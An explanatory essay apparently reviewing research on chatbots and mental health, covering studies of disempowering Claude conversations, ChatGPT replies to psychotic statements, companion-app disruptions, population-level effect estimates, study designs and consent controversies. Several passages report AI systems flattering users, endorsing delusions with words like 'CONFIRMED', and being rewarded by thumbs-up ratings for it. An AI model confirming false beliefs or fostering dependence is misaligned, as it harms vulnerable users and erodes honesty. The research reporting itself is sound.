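Psychiatrists tested ChatGPT with 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. Every version they tried often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so the test did not measure how the replies affect patients.

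In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They use the term for conversations that leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which a language model graded as none, mild, moderate or severe.

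About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. In these, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

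Claude rarely made up the false beliefs. Most often, a user raised a suspicion and Claude endorsed it, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". The user then built a larger theory on the endorsement and asked about it. Technical glitches and coincidences were treated as proof of surveillance. The theories usually grew as the conversation went on, and few users tested their beliefs against reality.

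Around 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. People ended relationships, moved away or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them continued to hold the belief. In a smaller group (0.018%), users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, typically with comments such as "it wasn't me", often after sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written.

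These transcripts are better evidence about mechanism than medical records, because they show a user stating a belief, Claude endorsing it, and the user then stating a larger one. They still can't show what the user would have come to believe without Claude. The grading was also rough, since the model's grades were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still have graded many moderate cases as severe. The researchers also counted conversations rather than users, so a few users whose beliefs escalated over many conversations could account for many of the cases.

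Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may therefore reward it for confirming delusions. The company won't learn of the problem from complaints if most of the people affected think the chatbot has shown them the truth.

Training can also reduce the problem. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 27% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 92% for the October version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the October version giving 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, though they disagreed with each other about roughly a quarter of the replies. Because these results cover only what ChatGPT wrote, they don't show whether fewer people became ill.

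### Nearly 50 cases

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder, and some families have sued.

These are best read as case reports, the detailed accounts of single patients in which doctors often first describe a new side effect. They can show how a crisis unfolded and suggest what to look for in larger studies, but they can't show how common such crises are, because the reporters went looking for them. Fifty people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but nobody knows how many similar cases the newspaper didn't hear about.

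The cases also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot's reply. If someone told ChatGPT about a suicidal plan and received a dangerous reply, the reply may have led them to act, or they may have acted anyway. Courts and doctors can examine one case closely enough to form a view, but adding up 50 such views wouldn't give a rate for the population.

### People who say a chatbot helped

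Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason they gave for using it was that they didn't want to burden other people. Most were already receiving clinical care, so a lack of access to therapists doesn't explain their use of chatbots.

Participants with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported benefits. But those who had had such thoughts, and who may most need help, also relied on chatbots more and described more replies that could have enabled harm.

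A survey like this can't reach anyone who died, and people who found AI useless may not have signed up. The Danish records provide some independent evidence of benefit. Alongside the 38 patients whom chatbots may have harmed, the psychiatrists found 32 who seemed to use them constructively, for example to talk through problems, learn about their illness or ease loneliness.

Trials have found that specialised therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems. Most of the evidence that chatbots help in acute crises comes from users' own accounts. These deserve to be taken seriously, but like the accounts of harm, they can't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

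### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

A company can also upset its users by taking a chatbot away or changing it. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app without warning, amid pressure from regulators and concerns about safety. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that the companions were no longer the same. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that users mourned and that their mental health worsened.

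In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. For most users this was a routine upgrade, but others described GPT-4o as a friend and its removal as a bereavement. They protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. An analysis of the protest found that people objected partly because they relied on GPT-4o for practical tasks and partly because they felt attached to it. They also wanted to be able to choose their own model.

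OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general-purpose assistant, not a companion. But these users had become attached to that particular model, and another model under the same name didn't feel to them like the one they knew.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Do and colleagues looked for similar events by searching the news for 79 chatbot apps with at least a million downloads, then searched separately for services that had closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and sorted them into six types:

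| Type of disruption | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate, a companion app, closes |
| Limits on how much people can talk or keep | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat history |
| Limits on what people can talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricts romantic chats for teenagers |
| A new underlying model | 4 | ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 |
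| Loss of one way to reach the chatbot | 2 | SpicyChat leaves Apple's App Store |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ends erotic role-play |

The researchers then rated each event on four risk factors that a company could assess before making a change. In 22 events, the change removed or restricted something that the relationship depended on. In nine, it directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children. In 20, the company gave no adequate warning. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations.

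To measure users' reactions, Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities devoted to the chatbots, covering the 90 days before and 14 days after each disruption. Only 19 of the events had a clear date and enough posts. Software labelled each post for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief.

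The researchers analysed these scores with an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would predict:

expected score = baseline + trend + control communities + jump + change in trend

The last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption. The control communities were Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and they help remove the influence of outside events, such as a frightening week in the news. The model was also hierarchical, meaning it estimated all 19 events together and pulled each estimate towards those for similar events. This keeps a small forum with noisy data from producing an extreme result.

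| Expression in posts | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | odds up 11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Anxiety | odds up 10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Stress | odds up 5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Emotional intensity of grief | up 0.23 SD | includes zero |

Two of the four intervals include zero, but Do and colleagues still report these results because they used a rule meant to keep the share of reported effects that point in the wrong direction to about 5% or less. They found no clear average jumps in depression or loneliness.

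The increases are small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts had sounded suicidal before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%, or two more posts in every thousand. The rise in stress also faded at a rate that would erase it in about two weeks.

When a change removed something that the relationship depended on, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% (interval 10% to 91%). Events without practical help for users had a 49% larger rise in the odds of loneliness. Because these estimates come from only 19 events and four risk factors, they justify looking closely at such changes but do not reliably rank them.

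### From posts to people

People who post in a forum about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. A sudden change may also affect who posts. Suppose a forum usually gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 sound suicidal. After a shutdown, 50 people who normally only read the forum write one post each, and three of these sound suicidal. The share rises from 2% to about 2.2%, as in the study, even if nobody feels worse.

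The way Do and colleagues chose events makes the average reaction look stronger. They required a record of users reacting badly for every change except the complete loss of a companion. Their results therefore describe changes that had already caused an outcry, and a typical software update would probably have less effect.

The software also classified the wording of posts rather than diagnosing the people who wrote them. Researchers had trained it on posts from forums about suicide, depression and similar problems, and had found it about 90% accurate. When only a few posts in a hundred are truly suicidal, a tool with that error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. This wouldn't matter much if false alarms were equally common before and after a disruption, but they may become more common when people write that a company "killed" their companion and they can't go on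 without her.

For these reasons, the study is better evidence that disruptions upset communities than of how many lives, if any, they endanger. Other research also supports the finding that disruptions cause distress. When Soulmate closed, a researcher collected accounts from 58 users, who often described the loss as a death. Some tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms.

### When a safety measure causes distress

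Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions, more than any other reason. Character.AI faced legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The ban was meant to protect teenagers, but some users found losing access highly distressing.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it began sending some sensitive conversations, including ones that showed emotional distress, to models it considered safer. Some users complained that this interrupted an established conversation and replaced the model they wanted to confide in. The people a safety measure is meant for may resent it most. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more severe people's mental health problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to respond to a crisis by steering them to emergency help.

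This is not a reason to leave a dangerous chatbot unchanged. Users post on Reddit about their distress within hours of losing a companion, but nobody posts about a crisis that the change prevented. A fair comparison would include both, and Do and colleagues could measure only the distress.

How people lose access also matters. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who became slightly less lonely without AI had volunteered and knew when the break would end. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI conversation would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

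Some ways of softening a change conflict with its purpose. Letting people keep an old model for a few months preserves the relationship, but if the company is withdrawing the model because it encourages delusions, the users who keep it may be the ones most at risk. Saved conversations and advance notice avoid this problem but may comfort people less.

A company can also reduce the distress long before it makes a change, by encouraging less attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a friendlier chatbot were sadder to lose it. A company that encourages more attachment may therefore do more harm when it has to correct a mistake.

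## Estimating effects on whole populations

Most of the effects described so far are averages for people who joined a trial. A government deciding whether to regulate chatbots, or a company about to change a chatbot that a billion people use, needs to know the effects on the whole population, including people who never use chatbots.

### Shares multiplied by effects

To find a population's average change, divide people into groups, multiply each group's share of the population by the average effect on that group, and add the results:

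average change = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

The average effect on a population is the sum of *p* × *e* across its groups, where *p* is a group's share of the population and *e* is the average effect on that group. Suppose a third of adults confide in chatbots and become 0.1 SD lonelier as a result, while nobody else changes. The average increase in loneliness is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0, or about 0.033 SD.

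In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, roughly a third of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Zhao and colleagues found a loneliness effect of 0.1 SD when people gave up AI. Multiplying these two figures would not give a sound forecast, because the people who gave up AI had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work, while many of the British users confided in a chatbot only now and then. The formula works only if each effect comes from the same kind of people as the share it multiplies.

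### Small shifts at the extremes

A tiny change in the average can go with a noticeable change in the number of people who are badly off. Suppose distress scores follow a normal curve (the bell curve), and the 2.3% of people at least 2 SD above the mean count as severely distressed. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, anyone who was 1.9 SD above the mean now reaches the threshold, and the share of people who are severely distressed rises to 2.9%. That is about a quarter more severe cases, from a change that hardly anyone would notice in themselves.

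If only a third of people are affected, the share is 2/3 × 2.28% + 1/3 × 2.87%, or about 2.5%. The table adds two examples in which a few people are harmed much more than the rest:

| What happens | Average change | Share beyond the threshold | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.28% | – |
| Everyone gets worse by 0.1 SD | 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 6,000 |
| A third get worse by 0.1 SD | 0.033 SD | 2.47% | 2,000 |
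| One in 30 gets worse by 1 SD | 0.033 SD | 2.73% | 4,500 |
| 30% get better by 0.1 SD and 3% get worse by 1 SD | 0 | 2.54% | 2,600 |

Concentrating the same total harm in one person in 30, instead of spreading it across the population, more than doubles the number of extra cases. When small benefits to many people cancel out large harms to a few, the average stays the same, but the number of severely distressed people still rises.

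All these figures assume that scores follow a normal curve, that everyone in a group changes by the same amount, and that non-users are unaffected. They also assume that chatbot users start out no more distressed than other people, which is doubtful because lonely people seem more likely to use chatbots. If more users start close to the threshold, a small change will move more of them across it.

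Real distress scores don't follow a normal curve either. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* (Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2019) analysed 21 years of data from an American health survey that scores distress from 0 to 24. Most people score close to zero, and beyond that the number falls by a roughly constant proportion with each extra point. On average, 3.6% score 13 or more, the usual cut-off for severe distress.

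On this scale, 0.1 SD is 0.39 points, the average increase if about four people in ten went up by one point. Given how quickly the number of people falls as scores rise, that would raise the share above the cut-off by 8 to 10%, from 3.6% to about 3.9%. The rise calculated from the normal curve was 26%. If only a third of the population were affected, the share would reach about 3.7%.

Nobody could detect such a change from national trends. Between 1997 and 2017, before today's chatbots existed, the share above the cut-off varied from year to year, ranging from 2.9% to 4.2%.

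### Small risks spread over many people

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk is much higher for older mothers, but women under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for about half of all cases, while women of 40 and over accounted for 13%.

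The same arithmetic could apply to chatbots. If a chatbot raises the risk of depression by one in 1,000 for 30% of the population, it causes 300 cases per million people. If it also raises the risk by one in ten for a very vulnerable 0.1%, it causes another 100. Even perfect treatment of the vulnerable group would leave three-quarters of the cases.

A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Making a chatbot slightly less flattering might prevent thousands of cases, though no user could tell that it had helped them. When each person benefits only slightly, even rare side effects can outweigh the benefits. Rose cited a cholesterol drug that seemed to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. A company that makes its chatbot colder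 for everyone should therefore check what happens to the people who were getting comfort from it.

Rose also pointed out that a cause is hardest to identify when everyone is exposed to it. As the epidemiologist Michael Marmot explains in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), if everyone had smoked the same amount, smoking would not show up as a cause of lung cancer, because it couldn't explain why one person fell ill and another didn't. Smoking did vary among British civil servants, but age, smoking and job level together still explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

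If all the leading chatbots become warmer at about the same time, comparing one user with another will mostly show who is susceptible to warmth. Researchers would need to compare populations that have different chatbots, or the same population at different times, to estimate the effect of the warmth itself.

### When vulnerable people respond differently

Rose's approach works best when the whole population moves together, as seems to happen with drinking. Reininghaus, Rauschenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Public Mental Health in internationaler Perspektive*, describe Rose's finding that a population's average drinking closely tracks its share of problem drinkers. Obesity may not follow this pattern, and Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubt that shifting the whole population is necessarily the best way to prevent it.

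*How is the distribution of psychological distress changing over time?* (Gondek, Lacey and colleagues, 2021) compared British people born in 1958 with those born in 1970, using nine yes-or-no questions about symptoms, and found that the whole distribution had shifted towards more distress. In their early thirties, 54% of the older generation had no symptoms, compared with 34% of the younger one. The share with two or more symptoms rose from 25% to 42%.

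Between the ages of 42 and 50, however, symptoms became more unevenly spread among the people born in 1958. The share with no symptoms rose from 37.7% to 43.3%, and the share with four or more rose from 13.2% to 15.4%. The average stayed at 1.54 symptoms, so it did not reveal either change.

Chatbots could easily have the second kind of effect, with most people unaffected or slightly better off and a few much worse off. If so, it would make sense to concentrate on people at high risk. Reininghaus and colleagues warn that this approach can stigmatise those it singles out, and that new people will keep getting into trouble if nobody changes the conditions that put them at risk. A company can do both by changing its chatbot's default manner and looking for users in crisis. But to know which matters more, researchers have to measure both the average effect and how much effects vary between people.

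### What each kind of study can show

No single type of study supplies all the numbers that the formula needs.

| Study | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of model variants | The effect of one design compared with another | It often has no group without AI, and the variants may differ in unintended ways |
| Deactivation experiment | The effect of giving up AI for a few weeks | It excludes people who refuse to stop, and participants know which group they are in |
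| Staggered release | The effect of getting a new version earlier | Places that get it first may differ from the rest |
| Outage or ban | The effect of suddenly losing access | It may be too short, and people switch to another chatbot |
| Interrupted time series | A change that begins on a known date | Something else may have happened on that date |
| Panel survey | Whether people who use chatbots more later become worse off | Something else may cause both, and people drop out |
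| Company logs linked to a survey | How recorded use relates to what users report | Non-users are missing, and only some users answer |

A trial of model variants measures the effect of being assigned to a particular version, which may differ from the effect of the quality the researchers meant to vary. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of researchers who instruct a chatbot to be civil and then ask whether civility improves people's views of democratic institutions. The instruction might also make the chatbot vaguer or quicker to agree. A regulator writing a general rule about civility or flattery needs to separate these effects, but a company deciding whether to release that exact version doesn't.

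Few trials include people who go without AI. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) reviewed prominent research and found relatively little that estimated the effect of using a chatbot compared with abstaining. Deactivation experiments fill part of this gap, but they show what happens when one person stops while friends and colleagues carry on, not what would happen if everybody stopped. Zhao and colleagues point out that these experiments may become more necessary as the number of people who have never used AI falls.

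Selection and dropout can undo much of the benefit of randomising. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants, and by the end of the break the dropout rate was about 12 percentage points higher in the control group than among the abstainers. If these extra leavers had become half an SD less lonely than the controls who stayed, losing them would make the control group look about 0.07 SD lonelier. The estimated effect was 0.10 SD. There is no evidence that the leavers differed in this way, but a modest difference between leavers and stayers could account for much of the estimated effect.

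Instead of asking people to stop, researchers can offer a chatbot to some and not to others. Many people may ignore the offer, so suppose only a fifth take it up. If the chatbot changes its users by 0.1 SD and affects nobody else, the two groups will differ by an average of 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 SD. Researchers can divide this difference by 0.2 to recover the effect on users, provided that the offer did nothing to people who ignored it. But they need 25 times as many participants as they would if everyone took up the offer, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference they are trying to detect.

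### Releases, outages and surveys over time

A company could release a new version of its chatbot in some towns before others. Researchers would then compare how people in each group of towns changed over the same months. If loneliness fell by 0.05 SD in towns with the new version and by 0.08 SD in towns without it, the estimated effect would be an increase of 0.03 SD. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that loneliness would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. The assumption is reasonable if the company chose the order at random, but much less so if it started with its richest customers.

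ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, in November 2022. To study its effect on students, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where AI could easily do the students' work with courses where it couldn't, before and after the release. According to the paper, the models, students' use of them and teachers' rules all kept changing afterwards. Its estimates therefore cover everything that followed the release, not the effect of one model.

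A Chinese online mental health community gave all its counsellors an AI agent at the same time, so none were left without it to serve as a comparison group. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) therefore compares the community with a rival platform that had no AI, and compares the counsellors with themselves in the same months of the previous year. The rival platform might have had an unusual year, and the counsellors might have been losing interest anyway, but the two problems are less likely to have both produced the same wrong answer.

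Outages and bans let researchers observe people who would never have volunteered to stop using chatbots. However, an afternoon's outage shows only the effects of an afternoon without ChatGPT, and some of those effects will be annoyance at the outage itself. Researchers often study such events with an interrupted time series, as Do and colleagues did for sudden changes to companion apps.

Researchers can follow people for much longer by surveying them repeatedly, but it's hard to tell whether chatbot use or a change in wellbeing came first. In their second survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and wellbeing at the same time. As a check, they estimated each person's chatbot use at a point between the two surveys by combining the two measurements and adding random noise. Higher estimated use was still associated with lower wellbeing. But the estimate included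 use from the second survey, so people might still have used chatbots more because they already felt worse.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger design. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who had never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for a year with app logs as well as questionnaires, and see who became depressed. They would also measure social media use, family income, friendships and earlier mental health. Excluding teenagers who already have a diagnosis makes it less likely that depression led participants to use chatbots, but doesn't rule it out, because someone may start confiding in a chatbot during the unhappy months before a diagnosis.

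Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Longer studies have a different problem because the chatbot changes while they are running. A study of ChatGPT that ran throughout 2025 would have covered several versions of GPT-4o, including April's especially flattering one, and then GPT-5. Researchers can record which model each person used each day, but the effects of one version may continue after another replaces it. For example, someone who fell out with her sister on the April model's advice may still not be speaking to her in September.

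### Friends of users

Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them, although we assumed otherwise in the examples so far. If a man stops phoning his mother for recipes because he asks ChatGPT instead, she loses the conversation too, even if she has never used a chatbot. Epidemiologists and economists call this spillover.

Suppose a third of people use chatbots and become 0.10 SD lonelier. Everyone else is a friend of a user, hears from them less, and becomes 0.03 SD lonelier. A comparison of users with non-users would find a difference of 0.07 SD. If researchers multiplied that by a third, they would estimate a population effect of 0.023 SD. The true average is 1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.03, or 0.053 SD, more than twice as large. Spillover onto non-users could also be beneficial, for example if they are relieved that a friend now takes his complaints about work to a chatbot.

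Randomising whole schools or regions solves most of this problem. If researchers give pupils at 50 schools one version of a chatbot and pupils at another 50 schools a different version, they can compare all the pupils, including those who never use it. Most of a pupil's friends are at the same school, so the comparison picks up most of the effects on friends. It would miss effects on friends elsewhere, and on parents unless the researchers surveyed them too.

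A two-stage design can also measure the spillover separately. Researchers first randomly assign each school to offer a chatbot to none, a third or two-thirds of its pupils, and then randomly choose which pupils get the offer. They can then compare pupils without the offer at schools where two-thirds have it with pupils at schools where nobody does. Any difference beyond chance must come from other pupils' access. Public health researchers already randomise whole communities. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such trials, cites one in Honduras that tested a maternal and child health programme.

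Spillover isn't inevitable. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial that gave some patients access to a chatbot, found that seeing these patients didn't change how doctors treated their patients without access. This result only covers doctors' decisions, and influence between friends may well work differently.

### What companies can see

A company can study the conversations on its servers without anyone reading them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyze more than three million conversations. The model first checked each conversation for five broad themes, including loneliness and dependence. Only if it found a relevant theme did it answer a set of more detailed questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

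The software stored the answers under an internal user number and did not keep the text for the study. The user numbers let the team calculate what share of a person's conversations showed each sign, and follow heavy users of voice mode for three months. The team could also match the results to a short survey on ChatGPT's website, which 4,076 people completed.

This protects users' privacy but makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody can read the conversations behind a strange result. Phang and colleagues tested the questions on a small set of internal examples and analysed only English conversations. The survey appeared only on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so they will have missed some of the people they most wanted to reach. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on company data to studying the effects of smoking only in people who buy cigarettes.

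Outside researchers usually can't do even this much, because they don't know which version a user received in an A/B test, when the company changed the system prompt, or who stopped using the product. They can't rely on national surveys instead. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey links people's use of AI to their health.

### What users can donate

Users can give researchers their own chat histories, and in some countries they have a legal right to a copy. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to the researchers' website. They received $5 for their conversations and could leave out other files, such as images. The researchers did not collect the file containing names and phone numbers, though people often reveal such details in their chats.

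The donations contained 825,000 exchanges spanning about three years. Participants wrote most of them before they knew a researcher would see them, so they had little reason to behave differently. Each exchange is labelled with its date and model, so outsiders can see what changed when OpenAI replaced one model with another. Over the period, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to discuss next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The rise was most noticeable after the release of GPT-4o, but people were also becoming more used to chatbots, so the new model may not have caused all of it.

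Donated chat histories can also reveal uses that people don't consider their main one. In the first survey of Character.AI users, originally published as *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), few people named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of those who donated their chats had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship.

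Donors are unusual, which makes it difficult to generalize from them. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and just four of their 300 donors were 65 or older. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes another project, in which 767 of 2,884 participants donated their ChatGPT histories. When researchers later asked these donors for their histories again, 425 provided them, or 15% of the original 2,884 participants.

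In the Character.AI survey, people with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate their chats. Suppose 10% of users are in distress, and 30% of them donate compared with 20% of everyone else. One in seven donors would then be in distress, compared with one in ten users. Because Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone before asking for chats, they could correct for this difference. Researchers who collect only chats can't tell how much their donors differ from users as a whole.

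### A study that could be done

Suppose a company with many users plans to make its chatbot less flattering. It could make the change in a random half of several hundred towns, then in the rest six months later. An independent survey organisation would recruit adults in every town, whether or not they used the chatbot, and measure their loneliness, social contact and mood at the start and after six months. During those six months, the company would make only urgent safety fixes to either version.

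The number of people needed depends on the effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is about 1,570. If the new version helps a third of adults by 0.1 SD and nobody else, the average difference is 0.033 SD, and each group needs about 14,100. Three adjustments change this number:

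- Researchers can allow for how lonely people were at the start. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls to 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the original, or 7,200.
- People in the same town resemble each other, so each one adds a little less information. If 50 people per town finish the study and 1% of the variation in loneliness is between towns, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49, to 10,700.
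- If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 13,400 to keep 10,700.

The whole study would need about 27,000 people in 430 towns. At the $22.25 that Zhao and colleagues paid each participant who completed all their surveys, payments would total about $600,000. The correlation and the similarity within towns are guesses, which researchers could replace with figures from existing surveys. The assumed effect size matters more, because halving it would quadruple the sample to more than 100,000.

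The study would estimate the average effect on everyone in a town, including users' friends who live there. If it found no difference, its 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.02 SD either way, which would rule out an average effect as large as the 0.033 SD in the first example. But the study would measure the effect of chatbots' design. A similar study of the effect of using chatbots would have to remove them from whole towns.

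Surveys of this size would still be too small to measure effects on the people who are worst off. Detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.47% in the share beyond the threshold would require about 92,000 people in each group, even before allowing for dropout and for similarities between people in the same town. But hospitals already record admissions for psychosis and self-harm among everyone in an area. If the company changed its chatbot town by town in random order, researchers could compare those records between towns without recruiting anyone.

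## Whether users have given informed consent

If a company made its chatbot less flattering in a random half of several hundred towns and then surveyed residents, the respondents would have agreed to the survey, but nobody would have agreed to the change in the chatbot. Companies already make such changes without asking users, both in A/B tests and in ordinary releases.

### What consent requires

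Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands what will be done and what it may cause. Under the American rules in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, researchers must use language people understand, give them enough time to decide, and minimise coercion and undue influence. Govinfo's *45 CFR § 46.117* (2015) also requires researchers to tell people that they can stop at any time without penalty. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who says participants also need a description of the research and its foreseeable risks, and someone to contact.

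Consent therefore needs information, understanding, voluntariness and the ability to withdraw. A chatbot company might claim to have it on three grounds:

| | Terms of service | Notice that the user is talking to AI | Choice of chatbot personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | May mention research in general, but not a particular test or its risks | Covers what the chatbot is, not what the company trained it to do | Covers the style, not its effects |
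| Understanding | Poor, since hardly anyone reads them | Good on the one fact it covers | Good about tone, poor about what a month of it may do |
| Voluntariness | Accept everything or go without | Offers no choice | A real choice from the company's menu |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the product | Stop using the product | Switch styles, if the company keeps the others |

A notice that a chatbot is an AI helps users who might otherwise take it for a person. But a user can know that her companion is software without knowing whether the company trained it to keep her from leaving.

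Users come closest to giving consent when they choose a chatbot's personality. A company could make that choice better informed by stating beside the "friendly" option that, in a month-long trial, people who used friendlier chatbots were sadder to lose them. Users who had grown attached would still find it hard to withdraw their consent, because they would lose something they valued by leaving.

### A week on Facebook

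The best-known dispute about consent to a product test concerns Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the lists of friends' posts on its main page. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

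In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts used a smaller share of positive words in their own posts, by 0.1 percentage points, and a larger share of negative words, by 0.04 points. No effect on emotional wording was larger than 0.02 SD. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the 0.1-point difference amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks. Word counts are a poor measure of mood, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone felt worse. But anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be selected, so the participants must have included some people with depression, who may have reacted more strongly.

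The researchers wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor (Verma, 2014) defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. By the four conditions above, it hadn't, because users didn't know about the experiment and so could neither refuse nor leave it.

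The size of the effect doesn't seem to have mattered much to the public. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) analysed 2,790 comments on news articles about the study. Some commenters were upset to learn that Facebook ran experiments at all, and others that it could manipulate feelings. Many wanted to know whether they had been included but had no way to find out. Others thought it was no big deal. People who comment on news articles are not a random sample, but their reasons show that objecting to being experimented on is different from objecting to being manipulated, and a company could address one objection without the other.

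### Koko's messages

Koko is a nonprofit service where people in distress receive support from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced a test in which helpers could have GPT-3, an early language model, draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected. Morris wrote on Twitter that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people, that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times halved.

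Recipients saw a note that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Morris told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had also explained this when users signed up. Yet he wrote that the benefit vanished once people learned that a machine had helped, which they should have known from the start if every message carried the note. Morris may have been describing his own reaction, since he had no official data to share. Or many recipients may not have taken in the note, in which case Koko had given them information they didn't understand.

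Morris said the test was exempt from informed consent. According to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, most of Koko's users were adolescents, and critics objected that no review board had examined the test first.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to people and did not tell users that AI had written the arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

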